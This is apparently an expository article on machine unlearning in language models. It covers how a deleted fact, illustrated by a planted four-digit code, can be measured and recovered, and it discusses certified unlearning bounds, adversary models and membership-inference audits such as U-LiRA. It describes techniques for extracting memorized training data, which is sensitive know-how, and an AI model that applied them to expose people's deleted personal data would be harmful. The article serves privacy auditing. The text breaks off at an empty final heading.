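# Measuring whether a deleted fact can be recovered: distinguishability and recovery success in approximate unlearning

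## Deleting a fact from a trained model, and the two ways to test it

Machine unlearning is the study of how to remove the effect of particular training data from a trained model. It grew out of privacy law. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to have companies erase their personal data. Researchers often take that right to cover models trained on the data as well, but *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) describes this reading as still open to debate. Developers have since also wanted to remove copyrighted text and knowledge that could help someone build a weapon from their models.

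A company can delete a record from a database because the record is stored in one place. A language model, a program that predicts the next piece of a text, holds the results of its training across a very large set of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time to make the training text more probable. Each record changes many weights, which are also changed by many other records. Deleting the record from the database afterwards does not change the weights, which is why Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning*, call deleting raw data alone "relatively meaningless".

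In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) showed that a model can retain details of a single training record. They added one sentence, "My social security number is 078-05-1120", to five megabytes of financial news and trained a model on the result. The model had about 600,000 weights, too few to memorize the whole text, but it completed the remaining digits when given the sentence up to "078-". In another run, they inserted "The random number is 281265017" and ranked the possible numbers by the probability the model gave each. The inserted number ranked first and was about fifteen times as probable as the second, which differed from it in one digit.

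*Unmasking the Secret Code* (Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues, 2026) uses an invented email from Noel Adler that ends with a four-digit code, 2893. Suppose a company has trained a model on this email, and Adler now asks the company to delete the code. A random four-digit code makes a clean example because nobody can deduce it. A blind guess has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being correct, and a hundred different guesses have a 1 in 100 chance of including the code.

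Whether the weights store such a number depends on how training presented it. Schwarzschild and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B on bank customers' queries that included planted codes (fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset). When a code appeared only in the reply the model had to learn, 16 appearances were enough for the median code to rank first among all 10,000 candidates. When the code also appeared in the input, the model learned to copy it from there. When the researchers then blanked the code out of the input, the median code ranked no better than about 4,350th even after 64 appearances, which is close to chance.

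A code's rank also depended on the rest of the training data. Codes that appeared four times had a median rank of about 970 when every planted code appeared four times, but a median rank of one when some other codes appeared more often. What the weights store about Adler therefore depends partly on other people's records, and nobody knows how to remove only Adler's share.

### Retraining and its substitutes

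The sure way to get a model unaffected by Adler's email is to train a new one without it. The data to be deleted, here Adler's email, are the *forget set*, and the rest of the training data are the *retain set*. A model trained from scratch on the retain set alone is the *retrained model*, and it is the standard for judging whether a deletion succeeded.

In *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) write A for the training algorithm, D for the full dataset and S for the forget set. The *original model* is A(D) and the retrained model is A(D∖S). An unlearning algorithm U takes the original model and the data and produces the *unlearned model*, U(A(D), S, D). The starting weights and the order of the data are random, so two retraining runs produce different weights. The comparison is therefore between the distributions of unlearned and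 retrained models, and an unlearned model does not have to match the weights of any one retrained model.

Retraining takes a lot of compute, and each new request requires another run, although a company could handle requests in batches. Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models*, consider retraining generally infeasible for these models, and add that outside auditors cannot do it either because they lack the proprietary data. The reference is therefore missing for the models people most want to test. One workaround is to teach a model invented facts by fine-tuning, so that producing the reference takes only a second fine-tuning run. However, Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, found signs that such tests overstate how robust unlearning is for facts learned in the main phase of training.

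*Exact unlearning* gives the same guarantee as retraining for less work. The best-known scheme, SISA, splits the training data into parts and saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model at intermediate stages. When Adler's request arrives, the company goes back to a checkpoint saved before the model trained on Adler's email and retrains from there without it. A company can only do this if it split the data and saved checkpoints during the original training. According to *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo, 2026), exact methods either work only for simple models, such as k-means clustering, or rely on splitting the data, which reduces accuracy.

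*Approximate unlearning* changes the original model's weights directly instead of retraining. Gradient ascent runs training in reverse on the forget set, so that Adler's email becomes less probable. Other methods fine-tune the model on the retain set, on the assumption that it will gradually forget the forget set, or alternate between the two. Most of these methods offer no guarantee. A smaller family, *certified unlearning*, has a proof that bounds how far apart the unlearned and retrained models can be, in terms of two numbers, ε and δ. Most such proofs require a convex loss, meaning an error surface with a single valley, which neural networks don't have.

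According to Bogen and colleagues, most unlearning methods for generative models make certain outputs less likely but may leave the information in the weights, so they would not call much of this removal. A test is needed to determine whether the information remains in a given model.

### Telling that the number was there, and getting it out

*Distinguishability* is whether an adversary can tell that the model once held Adler's number. The adversary receives a model that is either unlearned or retrained and has to say which. The score is the *advantage*, the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. An adversary who says "unlearned" for 70% of the unlearned models and 20% of the retrained ones has an advantage of 0.5, and one who guesses at random has an advantage of zero. The usual test is *membership inference*, which uses a model's behaviour to guess whether an example was in its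 training data.

*Recovery success* is the share of deleted facts that an adversary obtains with a stated level of access and budget. If a company deletes the numbers of 100 people like Adler and an attack retrieves 40 of them, recovery success is 40%. If the same attack retrieves one of the 100 by luck from a model retrained without them, the *excess recovery* is 39 percentage points.

Deeb and Roger give a strict version of this second test. If Adler's number had been 2894 instead of 2893, the weights after unlearning should not be predictably different. In symbols, I(U(θ); Y) = 0, where θ is the original weights, U(θ) is the weights after unlearning, Y is the answer, and I is mutual information, or how much can be learned about one quantity from another. A random four-digit number carries log₂ 10,000, or about 13.29, bits of information, and complete removal leaves none of them in the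 weights. Experiments can refute a claim of complete removal much more easily than they can confirm it. A successful attack on an unguessable fact proves that the method had only hidden the information, but an attack may fail just because it was a poor one.

The two scores are connected because any recovery attack can also be used as a distinguishing test. A tester who knows the number, as an auditor would, runs the attack on a model of unknown origin and answers "unlearned" whenever the attack returns 2893. The test's true positive rate is the attack's success rate on unlearned models, and its false positive rate is the attack's success rate on retrained ones, so its advantage equals the excess recovery. If no adversary can tell the unlearned model from a retrained one, then no adversary with the same access and budget can achieve any excess recovery.

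A model can prevent a deleted fact from being recovered and still be distinguishable from a model retrained without that fact. If the unlearned model refuses every question about Adler, it may never reveal the number. But a retrained model would have treated Adler like any other stranger and perhaps made up a number, so a single question is enough to expose the deletion.

### Adversary models

Both scores depend on the attacker. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026), a framework for testing unlearning in models that handle both text and images, reports access, query budget, number of restarts and success separately for each variant of an attack. These details matter because an adversary with 10,000 guesses and a way to check them can always find Adler's number, whatever the model and even without one.

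Adversaries with the least access see only the replies that any customer sees. In *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (2026), the adversary reads text outputs and tries to find which questions the deletion covered, using a limited number of queries. Other adversaries see the probability of each possible output, or have the weights, as in part of *Label Leakage Attacks in Machine Unlearning* (2026), which studies classifiers. *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* (2026) lets the adversary query both the original and the unlearned model. *Label Leakage Attacks* excludes this possibility because operators usually have to take the original offline at once.

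An attacker's prior knowledge can matter as much as its access to the model. Deeb and Roger's attacker already has 628 of the deleted facts and uses them to try to recover 157 others. Because the facts are independent, fine-tuning on the known ones cannot teach the model the rest and can only bring back what the weights still hold. Sarmasarkar and colleagues assume an adversary who knows the training and unlearning algorithms, the initial weights and the order of the data. Almost no outsider would know this much, but the assumption is useful for an audit because the guarantees of the certified methods they test cover even this adversary, so a successful attack would disprove them.

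Such an adversary has to train models, which is the most expensive part of the test. For one of its baseline measurements, *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* (2024) used 128 *shadow models*. The tester trains some of these models with an example and others without it to learn how the two kinds behave.

| Access | Prior knowledge | Budget | Attack on Adler's number | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
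| Sampled outputs only | Some prompts outside the forget set | Queries | Infer from odd replies that the deletion concerned Adler | *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* |
| Output probabilities | The question and the format of the answer | Queries and candidate answers, here up to 10,000 | Rank every four-digit number as an ending to Adler's email | Carlini and colleagues; Schwarzschild and colleagues |
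| Output probabilities | How to train comparable models | Training runs, such as 128 shadow models | Compare the model's behaviour on Adler's email with that of models with and without it | *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* |
| Outputs of the unlearned model | Both algorithms, initial weights, data order | Repeated runs of training and unlearning | Guess whether the model learned and then unlearned the email, or never saw it | Sarmasarkar and colleagues |
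| Weights | The training data, or none of them | Computing | Search the weights for traces of the deletion | *Label Leakage Attacks in Machine Unlearning* |
| Weights, with fine-tuning | Other deleted facts | Fine-tuning examples and steps | Fine-tune on other people's deleted numbers, then ask for Adler's | Deeb and Roger |
| Output probabilities of the original and the unlearned model | A dataset that may differ from the training data | Queries to both models | Look for the places where the two models disagree about Adler | *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* |

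The adversaries in these rows can't be strictly ranked from weakest to strongest. Someone who holds the weights can do everything a customer with queries can do, and more. But an adversary who can only query may have kept answers from the original model, and those answers can contain information that is no longer in the unlearned model's weights.

### Untraining and unlearning

Adler's request is ambiguous, and the right test depends on what it means. It could mean that the model should lose whatever it gained from this particular email, or that it should no longer know the number. Triantafillou and colleagues argue that the field has used "unlearning" for two different problems, and they propose to separate them. *Untraining* removes the influence of the given examples, so its target is the usual retrained model, A(D∖S). *Unlearning*, in their narrower sense, removes a whole concept or behaviour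 when the forget set contains only some examples of it. Its target is A(D∖S_full), a model that never trained on any example of that concept or behaviour, including those missing from the forget set.

They illustrate the difference between untraining and unlearning with a dataset of shapes and a forget set of two circles and one star. Perfect untraining gives the same result as retraining the model without these three shapes. The retrained model still classifies the two circles correctly because many other circles remain in the data, but it gets the star wrong because few other stars remain. Perfect unlearning of "being a circle or a star" would make the model misclassify all of them.

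The same thing can happen with Adler. Suppose the number appears in 17 emails and the forget set lists one of them. The number then appears 16 times in the retrained model's training data, which was enough for the median code to rank first in the GPT-OSS-20B experiment. If the unlearned model still ranks 2893 first, as the retrained model does, untraining has succeeded but unlearning has failed completely.

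At the other extreme, if the model never stored the number in its weights because the input always supplied it, untraining requires almost no change to the model. Triantafillou and colleagues make this point about any forget set of examples that the model did not memorise, and about models trained with differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can affect the trained model.

Membership inference is a suitable test of untraining. As a test of unlearning, it can give a false pass because it may find no sign that the forget set was in the training data while the model keeps everything it learned from similar examples outside that set. Deeb and Roger object to it on similar grounds. They argue that preventing misuse depends on whether the model still has the fact, whereas membership inference measures whether a particular text was in the training data. Recovery success is therefore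 a suitable test of unlearning, provided that the questions cover more than the listed examples. It can also test untraining, but only after one subtracts the same attack's success on a retrained model. Distinguishability can test unlearning too, as long as the reference model was trained without S_full.

The distinction matters in practice. Triantafillou and colleagues cite experiments with corrupted training data in which methods built for untraining failed badly once the forget set contained only part of the corruption. They acknowledge that their definition is limited, because no natural set S_full exists for a general ability such as detecting edges in images. S_full looks much easier to identify for Adler's number, since one can search the data for 2893, but a text search can still miss relevant examples.

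### When the retain set still gives the answer

Suppose one retained email says that Adler took over a predecessor's code, and another gives the predecessor's code as 2893 without mentioning Adler. No document in the retain set states Adler's code, yet a retrained model could well produce it. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Wu, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar example with an invented family. The deleted fact is that Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross. The model still contains the facts that Flores's husband is Xavier Ross and that Wyatt's father is Xavier Ross, and anyone who extracts both can deduce the deleted fact. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) also reports that unlearned facts can often be recovered by reasoning in several steps from related knowledge.

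A model may also chain facts together on its own during training. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), language models could identify an unnamed city as Paris after training on documents that contained only scattered hints.

Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, measured how much deleted text models can still reproduce after real retraining. They trained models of up to 2.8 billion weights and collected passages of 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) that the models completed exactly when given the first half. Then they removed every exact copy of those passages from the data and trained again from scratch. The retrained models still completed up to 40% of the passages word for word.

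Near-duplicates explained why each passage the researchers looked up had survived this exact filter. When they also removed any text that shared five consecutive tokens with a passage, about 1% of the passages survived, and these were increasingly simple patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the experiment with 1,000 memorised sequences and again found that a model that had never seen them completed a significant fraction.

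An evaluator who counted each completed passage as a failure of unlearning would thus have assigned retraining itself a failure rate of up to 40%. Excess recovery avoids that mistake by comparing the unlearned model with the retrained one. If both give Adler's number equally often, the excess is zero and the method has done what retraining would have done. Excess recovery is therefore the right figure for judging a method. Even then, anyone who asks still gets the number, so the harm to Adler should be judged by plain recovery success.

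The remedy in such a case is a larger forget set. In the Flores family, it is enough to delete the fact about either the husband or the father along with the one about the child. There are therefore several minimal forget sets, and a good method would delete only the facts in one of them. Wu and colleagues tested four unlearning methods on four language models, using 100 invented people and 48 kinship rules. The methods could suppress the target fact, but they either left enough related facts to deduce it or lost more than 20% of the unrelated facts while deleting a single target fact.

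## Proofs that bound how well any adversary can do

When an attack fails to recover Adler's number, a better attack might still succeed. A proof can rule out every attack at once, including attacks nobody has invented yet, if it shows that the distribution of unlearned models lies close to the distribution of retrained ones. Certified unlearning expresses this closeness with ε and δ. Take any yes-or-no test on a model. The probability that an unlearned model passes may be at most e^ε times the probability that a retrained model passes, plus δ, and the same limit holds with the two exchanged. In symbols, for every set T of possible models:

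Pr[U(A(D), S, D) ∈ T] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D∖S) ∈ T] + δ

Pr[A(D∖S) ∈ T] ≤ e^ε · Pr[U(A(D), S, D) ∈ T] + δ

Two distributions that satisfy both lines are *(ε, δ)-indistinguishable*. Retraining achieves ε = δ = 0. Setting ε = 1 lets the two distributions' probabilities differ by a factor of about 2.7, and δ is a small allowance for cases where they differ by more.

Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019) were among the first to apply this condition to deletion, in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*. They adapted it from differential privacy, which compares training runs on two datasets that differ in one record. A model trained with differential privacy therefore already satisfies the condition for any single record. But Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025) point out in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* that a guarantee of ε for one record weakens to kε for a forget set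 of k records, so ε = 1 becomes ε = 17 if Adler's number appears in 17 emails.

### What ε allows a tester

Let T be the set of models that an adversary would call "unlearned". The first inequality then becomes a limit on the adversary's error rates, which *That which we call private* (2019) gives for differential privacy:

TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ

Applying the second inequality to the models that the adversary would call "retrained" gives 1 − FPR ≤ e^ε · (1 − TPR) + δ. Humphries, Rafuse and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Membership Inference Attacks under Data Dependencies*, add the two lines and solve for the advantage, TPR − FPR:

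advantage ≤ (e^ε − 1 + 2δ) / (e^ε + 1)

For δ = 0, the adversary's advantage is at most (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1). *Bayesian Estimation of Differential Privacy* (2022) notes that this bound is tight, meaning that an adversary reaches it in some cases. At ε = 1 the bound is 0.46, so an adversary who sees unlearned and retrained models equally often is right at most 73% of the time.

An auditor can also use the same inequality to derive a lower bound on ε from a test's results. Suppose a test flags 10% of unlearned models and 1% of retrained ones. With δ = 0, e^ε must be at least 10, so ε is at least ln 10, or about 2.3, and a claim of ε = 1 for that method is false (leaving aside sampling error). The test's advantage is only 0.09, which by the advantage formula would show only that ε is at least 0.18. Error rates at a low false positive rate can therefore reveal a leak even when the advantage is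 small.

A single pair of ε and δ describes only coarsely what a tester can do. *Gaussian Certified Unlearning in High Dimensions* (2025) instead uses a curve that gives the lowest possible false negative rate for each false positive rate. In the Gaussian version, one number, μ, fixes the curve. Telling unlearned models from retrained ones must be at least as hard as telling, from a single draw, whether a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 has mean 0 or μ. With μ = 1, a tester who accepts a 1% false positive rate can catch at most about 9% of unlearned models. *Minimax Gaussian Mechanisms for Continual Machine Unlearning* (2026) applies this criterion to the full sequence of models that a company releases as deletion requests arrive, because an adversary may collect several of them.

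### What ε allows an attacker

The bound on recovery follows from the same definition. Fix any attack, and let T be the set of models from which it obtains Adler's number. Then:

success on the unlearned model ≤ e^ε · success on the retrained model + δ

If the attack makes random choices, the inequality holds for each choice and therefore on average. It holds whether the attacker queries the model, reads its weights or fine-tunes them, because these are all computations on the model, and a computation cannot make two distributions easier to tell apart. It also holds if the attacker knows other deleted facts. It does not cover an attacker who has another output of the same training run, especially the original model.

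Suppose an attacker has 20 guesses at Adler's four-digit number and the retain set contains no information about it. The attack succeeds on a retrained model with probability 20/10,000, or 0.002, averaged over all the numbers Adler might have had. On the unlearned model, the probability of success is at most about 0.005 at ε = 1 and about 0.30 at ε = 5. At ε = 10 the formula gives 44, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. The bound reaches 1 at about ε = 6.2, where e^ε is 500, or at about ε = 9.2 if the attacker has only one guess. These bounds assume δ = 0.

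| ε | Largest advantage | Largest true positive rate at 1% false positives | Largest recovery success with 20 guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 1.1% | 0.0022 |
| 1 | 0.46 | 2.7% | 0.0054 |
| 2.3 | 0.82 | 10% | 0.02 |
| 5 | 0.987 | 99.3% | 0.30 |
| 10 | 0.9999 | over 99.99% | no useful limit |

The row for ε = 5 shows why the two metrics need separate limits. A tester could be almost certain that a deletion took place, while an attacker with 20 guesses would still fail at least 70% of the time, because the deleted fact is much harder to guess than the answer to a yes-or-no question.

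*A Unified Framework for Adversary-Aware Differential Privacy Bounds* (Swanberg, Annamalai and colleagues, 2025) proves a related limit for models trained with differential privacy and applies it to passwords and personal data in language models. The limit depends only on the privacy parameters and on p, the attacker's chance of success without the model. For δ = 0 and a single target, it is e^ε/(e^ε − 1 + 1/p), which is close to e^ε · p when p is small but never exceeds 1. With p = 0.002 and ε = 5, the limit is 0.23, while e^ε · p is 0.30. *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries* (2022) had similarly compared the best attack with the best guess that ignores the model.

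These figures are upper bounds, and real attacks may fall far below them. Swanberg and colleagues mention differentially private training runs with ε between 10² and 10⁹ that still defeated the best reconstruction attacks. At such values the proof guarantees nothing, so a better attack could succeed.

The limit also depends on how often the attack succeeds on a retrained model. If other emails in the retain set let an attack on the retrained model succeed 40% of the time, a certificate with ε = 1 allows up to 78% on the unlearned model. Humphries and colleagues found a similar problem in differential privacy, where the usual bounds on membership inference assume that training records are independent. When they used clustering to make the training records resemble one another, membership inference could be perfect despite differentially private training.

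### Why low recovery does not imply indistinguishability

Suppose the unlearned model answers every question about Adler's code with a fresh random number. Twenty guesses then recover the code with probability 0.002, exactly as on a retrained model, so the excess recovery is zero. But if the retrained model always gives its most probable answer, an adversary can tell the two models apart by asking the same question twice. The retrained model always repeats its answer, while the unlearned model does so only once in 10,000 times. The advantage is 0.9999, and ε is at least ln 10,000, or 9.2.

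Recovery success is the probability of one event, that the attack returns 2893. Indistinguishability limits the difference in probability for every event, including those unrelated to the content of the deleted fact.

### Certified methods

Unlearned weights can be very close to the retrained ones and still reveal that a deleted example was in the training data. Guo and colleagues show this with a linear model in which each training example has its own weight, which is exactly zero if the example was never in the data. If an unlearning method shrinks this weight to a tiny non-zero value, the result is close to retraining, but anyone who reads the weight knows that the example was there. Certified methods therefore prove a limit on how far apart the unlearned and retrained weights can be, and then add enough random noise to hide a difference of that size.

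The standard formula for the Gaussian noise level is σ = d · √(2 ln(1.25/δ))/ε, where d is the largest possible distance. With ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, σ is about 4.8 times d, and halving ε doubles σ.

Guo and colleagues applied this idea to linear classifiers such as logistic regression. Their method uses the gradient and curvature of the loss to estimate how the deleted example shifted the optimum, then moves the weights back in a single step. For least-squares regression, whose loss is exactly quadratic, this step produces the same weights as retraining, so no noise is needed. For logistic regression, it leaves a small residual gradient whose direction could reveal the deleted example.

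The company must add a random linear term to the loss during the original training to hide the residual. The unlearned weights are then the exact optimum for a slightly different random term. If the random term is large compared with the residual, both versions are about equally likely, so an observer cannot tell which one produced the weights. The upper bound on the residual grows in proportion to the number of deletions, so the company must eventually retrain or accept a weaker guarantee.

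This proof relies on a convex loss with a unique minimum, so training on slightly different data leads to nearly the same weights from any starting point. In a neural network, removing one email early in training could in principle lead the weights to a different minimum. *Descend or Rewind?* (Mu and Klabjan, 2025) explains the difference by comparing two training runs, one with the forget set and one without it. Each step brings the runs closer together if the loss is strongly convex, but can push them further apart if it is not convex.

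In *Rewind-to-Delete* (Mu and Klabjan, 2024), the company limits this drift by loading a checkpoint from K steps before the end of training, running K steps on the retain set and adding Gaussian noise. It must also have added noise of the same size to the original model, and the retrained model in the comparison includes this noise too. The proof assumes that the loss is smooth, meaning its slope cannot change abruptly, that the size of gradients has a fixed limit, and that ε is at most 1. It also assumes that every training step uses the full dataset, which is not how large models are trained.

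Without convexity, redoing part of training may barely reduce the required noise. If the forget set is a tiny share of the data, the noise is proportional to (1 + ηL)^T − (1 + ηL)^K, where T is the number of training steps, K the number of final steps redone, η the step size and L the smoothness constant. With ηL = 0.01 and 1,000 training steps, redoing the last 500 steps reduces the noise by only 0.7% compared with redoing none, and redoing the last 900 reduces it by 37%. The noise reaches zero only when K = T, which is full retraining. These figures are for the worst case, which a certificate has to cover. Real training runs may diverge much less.

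Mu and Klabjan (2025) extend the proof to training on small random batches. They can bound the distance between the two runs only on average, and turning that average bound into a guarantee multiplies the noise by 1/√δ, or about 316 for δ = 10⁻⁵.

Koloskova and colleagues make no assumptions about the loss. Their method first shrinks the original model's weights, if necessary, so that their length is at most C₀. Any two models treated this way are at most 2C₀ apart, however the company trained them. The method then fine-tunes on the retain set, limiting every gradient to length C₁ and adding noise at every step. The noise gradually blurs the difference between the starting points, and the limit on gradients keeps fine-tuning from widening it too quickly. Afterwards the company can continue without noise, because further training on the retain set cannot restore the information that the noise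 has hidden.

The certificate holds for any network and any original training method, but the experiments were small. With ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, Koloskova and colleagues unlearned a tenth of the training images from networks of about 4,000 and 20,000 weights. In a larger test, they used a network that others had trained on public images and changed only its last few layers during unlearning. They name the number of weights as a limitation. If every weight receives noise of a given size, the total length of the noise vector grows with the square root of the number of weights. A model with 20 billion weights would receive a thousand times as much total noise as one with 20,000. Audits have so far not contradicted either certificate.

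### Which model serves as the reference

The certificate for Rewind-to-delete guarantees that the unlearned model is close to a retrained one, while Koloskova and colleagues require only that it be indistinguishable from the output of some reference algorithm that uses the retain set alone. If the reference is ordinary retraining, this is the definition of Guo and colleagues. For their own method, Koloskova and colleagues choose a different reference, which trains on the retain set and then goes through the same noisy fine-tuning, with nothing to forget. This reference appears only in the proof, so nobody has to run it.

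Mu and Klabjan call this a weaker, "post-processing" notion of unlearning. For example, even a method that replaces the model with random weights satisfies the looser definition with ε = 0, because the reference can also output random weights, yet anyone could tell the result from a properly retrained model.

How much the weakness matters depends on the metric. The looser definition still limits recovery, because the reference is produced without the deleted data and can reveal an unguessable number only by luck. It doesn't limit how easily an adversary can tell the unlearned model from a retrained one. The looser certificate would probably satisfy Adler, but someone who wants to conceal that any deletion took place would need the stricter one. *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning* (2026), which builds on the method of Koloskova and colleagues,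 warns that "certified" refers to closeness to the reference, not to passing a particular audit.

### The computational unlearning game

*Mirror Mirror on the Wall, Have I Forgotten it All?* (Brimhall, Mathew and colleagues, 2025) proposes a much stricter standard, taken from cryptography. An adversary chooses the training data, receives the original model, and then picks the forget set. A challenger produces an unlearned model and a retrained model and gives both to the adversary in random order. A method achieves *computational unlearning* if no efficient adversary can identify the unlearned model with a probability noticeably above one half. The definition has two versions, one where the adversary sees the models' weights and one where it can only query them.

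They played the game with image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, and tested three methods without guarantees and one certified method. The adversary used two scores to tell the models apart. One came from membership inference, and the other measured how far a model's outputs on slightly noisy forget-set images differed from the original model's. Over 128 trials per setting, the adversary was right more than 60% of the time at every forget-set size, and it was always right when the forget set was a whole class of 5,000 images.

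Many of the methods without guarantees were detectable because they pushed the membership score below that of a model that had never seen the images. The certified method failed differently, with the adversary identifying its output in every trial at all five noise levels from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻¹.

This result is consistent with the certificate, which does not cover an adversary who holds the original model. Brimhall and colleagues found that unlearned models usually stayed much closer to the original than retrained models did. This is expected, because unlearning starts from the original weights while retraining starts from new random ones. An adversary can therefore recognise that two models come from the same training run even if nothing about the forget set survives. Winning the game shows that the models are distinguishable, but it is weak evidence that anyone could recover a deleted fact.

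Two of their theorems turn this observation into a general limit. If training is random, a deterministic unlearning method cannot achieve computational unlearning, because the adversary can run the method on the original model and see which of the two candidates matches the result. This excludes the method of Guo and colleagues, which uses randomness during training but none during deletion. If training is deterministic, the adversary can retrain the model and look for a match, so the unlearned model must equal the retrained one exactly. Some simple algorithms meet this condition. For example, a nearest-neighbour classifier stores its examples and compares new cases with them, so deleting an example gives the same model as retraining without it.

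Another theorem concerns a company that keeps the original model and adds fresh noise to its answers. To win the game against an adversary who can make many queries, the company needs ε and δ to be practically zero. The adversary may also put the entire dataset into the forget set. The noisy answers must then be indistinguishable from those of an untrained model, which makes the model useless. Brimhall and colleagues do not extend this conclusion to noise added during training. They also suggest that a sufficiently tight certificate may be good enough when the adversary does not have the original model.

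### Slightly changed inputs

Even if unlearned and retrained models are indistinguishable as distributions, an individual model of each kind can respond differently to the same input. Hsu, Niroula and colleagues (2026), in *The Unseen Threat*, studied this in image classifiers by adding tiny disturbances to the forget-set images. *Residual knowledge* is the unlearned model's rate of correct answers on the disturbed images divided by the retrained model's rate. A ratio above 1 suggests that the unlearned model retains some information about the deleted image. On CIFAR-10, over 7% of forget-set images showed residual knowledge at a disturbance of about 0.03.

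Fine-tuning on the retain set left the ratio about as high as in the original model. Gradient ascent pushed it below 1 even on undisturbed images, meaning the unlearned model recognised them less often than a model that had never seen them. Hsu and colleagues consider a ratio below 1 more tolerable. That is true for recovery, but a ratio well below 1 makes the unlearned model just as distinguishable as one well above 1. Hsu and colleagues also propose a fine-tuning method that penalises the model for recognising disturbed copies of deleted images, which lowered the ratio on their benchmarks.

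Hsu and colleagues prove less than they claim when they call disagreement between an unlearned model and a retrained one "inevitable". They prove a lower bound on the probability that the two models disagree on an image or a slightly altered version of it, assuming that inputs lie on a high-dimensional sphere and that the models agree on at most half of it. With ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the bound is at most about 3 in 100,000. They also treat ε = δ = 0 as ruling out disagreement, but two models retrained from different random starting weights can disagree too. Disagreement between an unlearned and a retrained model is therefore evidence of incomplete deletion only if it exceeds the disagreement between two retrained models.

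The finding is compatible with the certificates. Searching for a revealing input is an attack on the model, so the limits on advantage and recovery already cover it, provided that the adversary receives nothing else from the training run. The measured ratios are more useful as a warning about tests that use only the exact forget-set examples. In Adler's case, the equivalent would be a model that no longer completes the original email but still gives the code when someone rewords the email slightly. Hsu and colleagues leave the extension to text for future work.

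## Membership tests against retrained models

Most approximate methods have no certificate, so testers can only find out how distinguishable the resulting models are from retrained ones by attacking them. The usual attack is membership inference. An ordinary membership test is used to determine whether a model was trained on an example. It works because models tend to have a lower loss on their training examples, meaning that they assign those examples a higher probability. After unlearning, the tester instead has to determine whether the model was trained on Adler's email and then unlearned it, or was never trained on it.

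An adversary who still looks for low loss can miss the deletion. If gradient ascent has made the email less probable than it would be under a model never trained on it, an ordinary membership test will classify the email as unseen with high confidence.

In *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues set up the new question as a game. A challenger trains a model, unlearns a forget set and flips a coin. The challenger then gives the adversary the unlearned model and, depending on the coin, either an example from the forget set or a fresh one from the same source. The adversary must say which kind of example it received. It knows the training and unlearning algorithms and can train models of its own. Random guessing gives an accuracy of 50%. Since both cases are equally likely, an accuracy of 70% means an advantage of 0.4.

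*Statistical Roughness-Informed Machine Unlearning* (Partohaghighi, Marcia and colleagues, 2026) compares an unlearned model's predictions on the forget set with those of a single retrained model. Retrained models also differ from one another, so a reliable test needs many of them.

### One rule for all examples, or one for each

The tests that need the least computation apply the same rule to every example, and Hayes and colleagues call them population attacks. In their baseline version, the tester splits the forget set in half and does the same with an equally large set of unseen examples. A simple classifier learns to separate forgotten from unseen examples using the unlearned model's outputs on the first halves, and the result is its accuracy on the second halves. This test needs no additional models, but it gives the adversary labelled outputs from the model under attack, which is unrealistic.

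Another population attack trains a classifier on retained and unseen examples, then counts how many forget-set examples it classifies as unseen. A method that pushes the loss on the forget set much too high will do well on this test, because it only measures whether those examples look unseen.

Population attacks are weak because examples differ in difficulty. Suppose a routine greeting has a loss of 1 in any model, while Adler's email has a loss of 5 in models that never saw it and 4 in models that unlearned it. An attacker using a single threshold for all texts would class a loss of 4 as "never seen", because it is high compared with most texts. Someone who knew the usual values for this email would find 4 suspiciously low.

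Hayes and colleagues therefore build a separate test for each example. Their test, U-LiRA, adapts an existing membership attack called LiRA, short for likelihood ratio attack. For Adler's email it would work as follows:

1. Draw many training sets that contain the email, train a model on each, and unlearn the email from each model.
2. Train another model on each of these sets without the email.
3. Give each model a score, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability it assigns to the correct answer. This stretches out the values near 1, so that 0.9 becomes 2.2 and 0.999 becomes 6.9, and makes the scores look more like a normal distribution.
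4. Fit a normal distribution to the scores of the unlearned models, with mean μᵤ and standard deviation σᵤ, and another to those of the retrained models, with μᵣ and σᵣ.
5. Compute the score o of the model under test and compare how likely it is under each distribution.

The estimated probability that the model unlearned the email is

P(unlearned) = N(o; μᵤ, σᵤ²) / [N(o; μᵤ, σᵤ²) + N(o; μᵣ, σᵣ²)]

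where N is the height of the normal curve at o. The adversary answers "unlearned" if the result is above one half. Suppose the unlearned models' scores have a mean of 2, the retrained models' scores have a mean of 0, and both have a standard deviation of 1. A score of 1.5 is then e, or about 2.7, times as likely for an unlearned model, which gives a probability of 73%. Over many models, this adversary would be right 84% of the time and have an advantage of 0.68.

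The test compares likelihoods because of the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a classical result in statistics. The lemma implies that if the adversary knew both distributions of models exactly, no other test with the same false positive rate could have a higher true positive rate. The practical version reduces each model to one score, estimates the distributions of scores from a limited number of models, and assumes they are normal. Each of these shortcuts can lose information, so a better adversary may exist. Hayes and colleagues show a case in which unlearning changed the distribution of scores so much that a normal curve fitted it badly.

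### What the stronger test found

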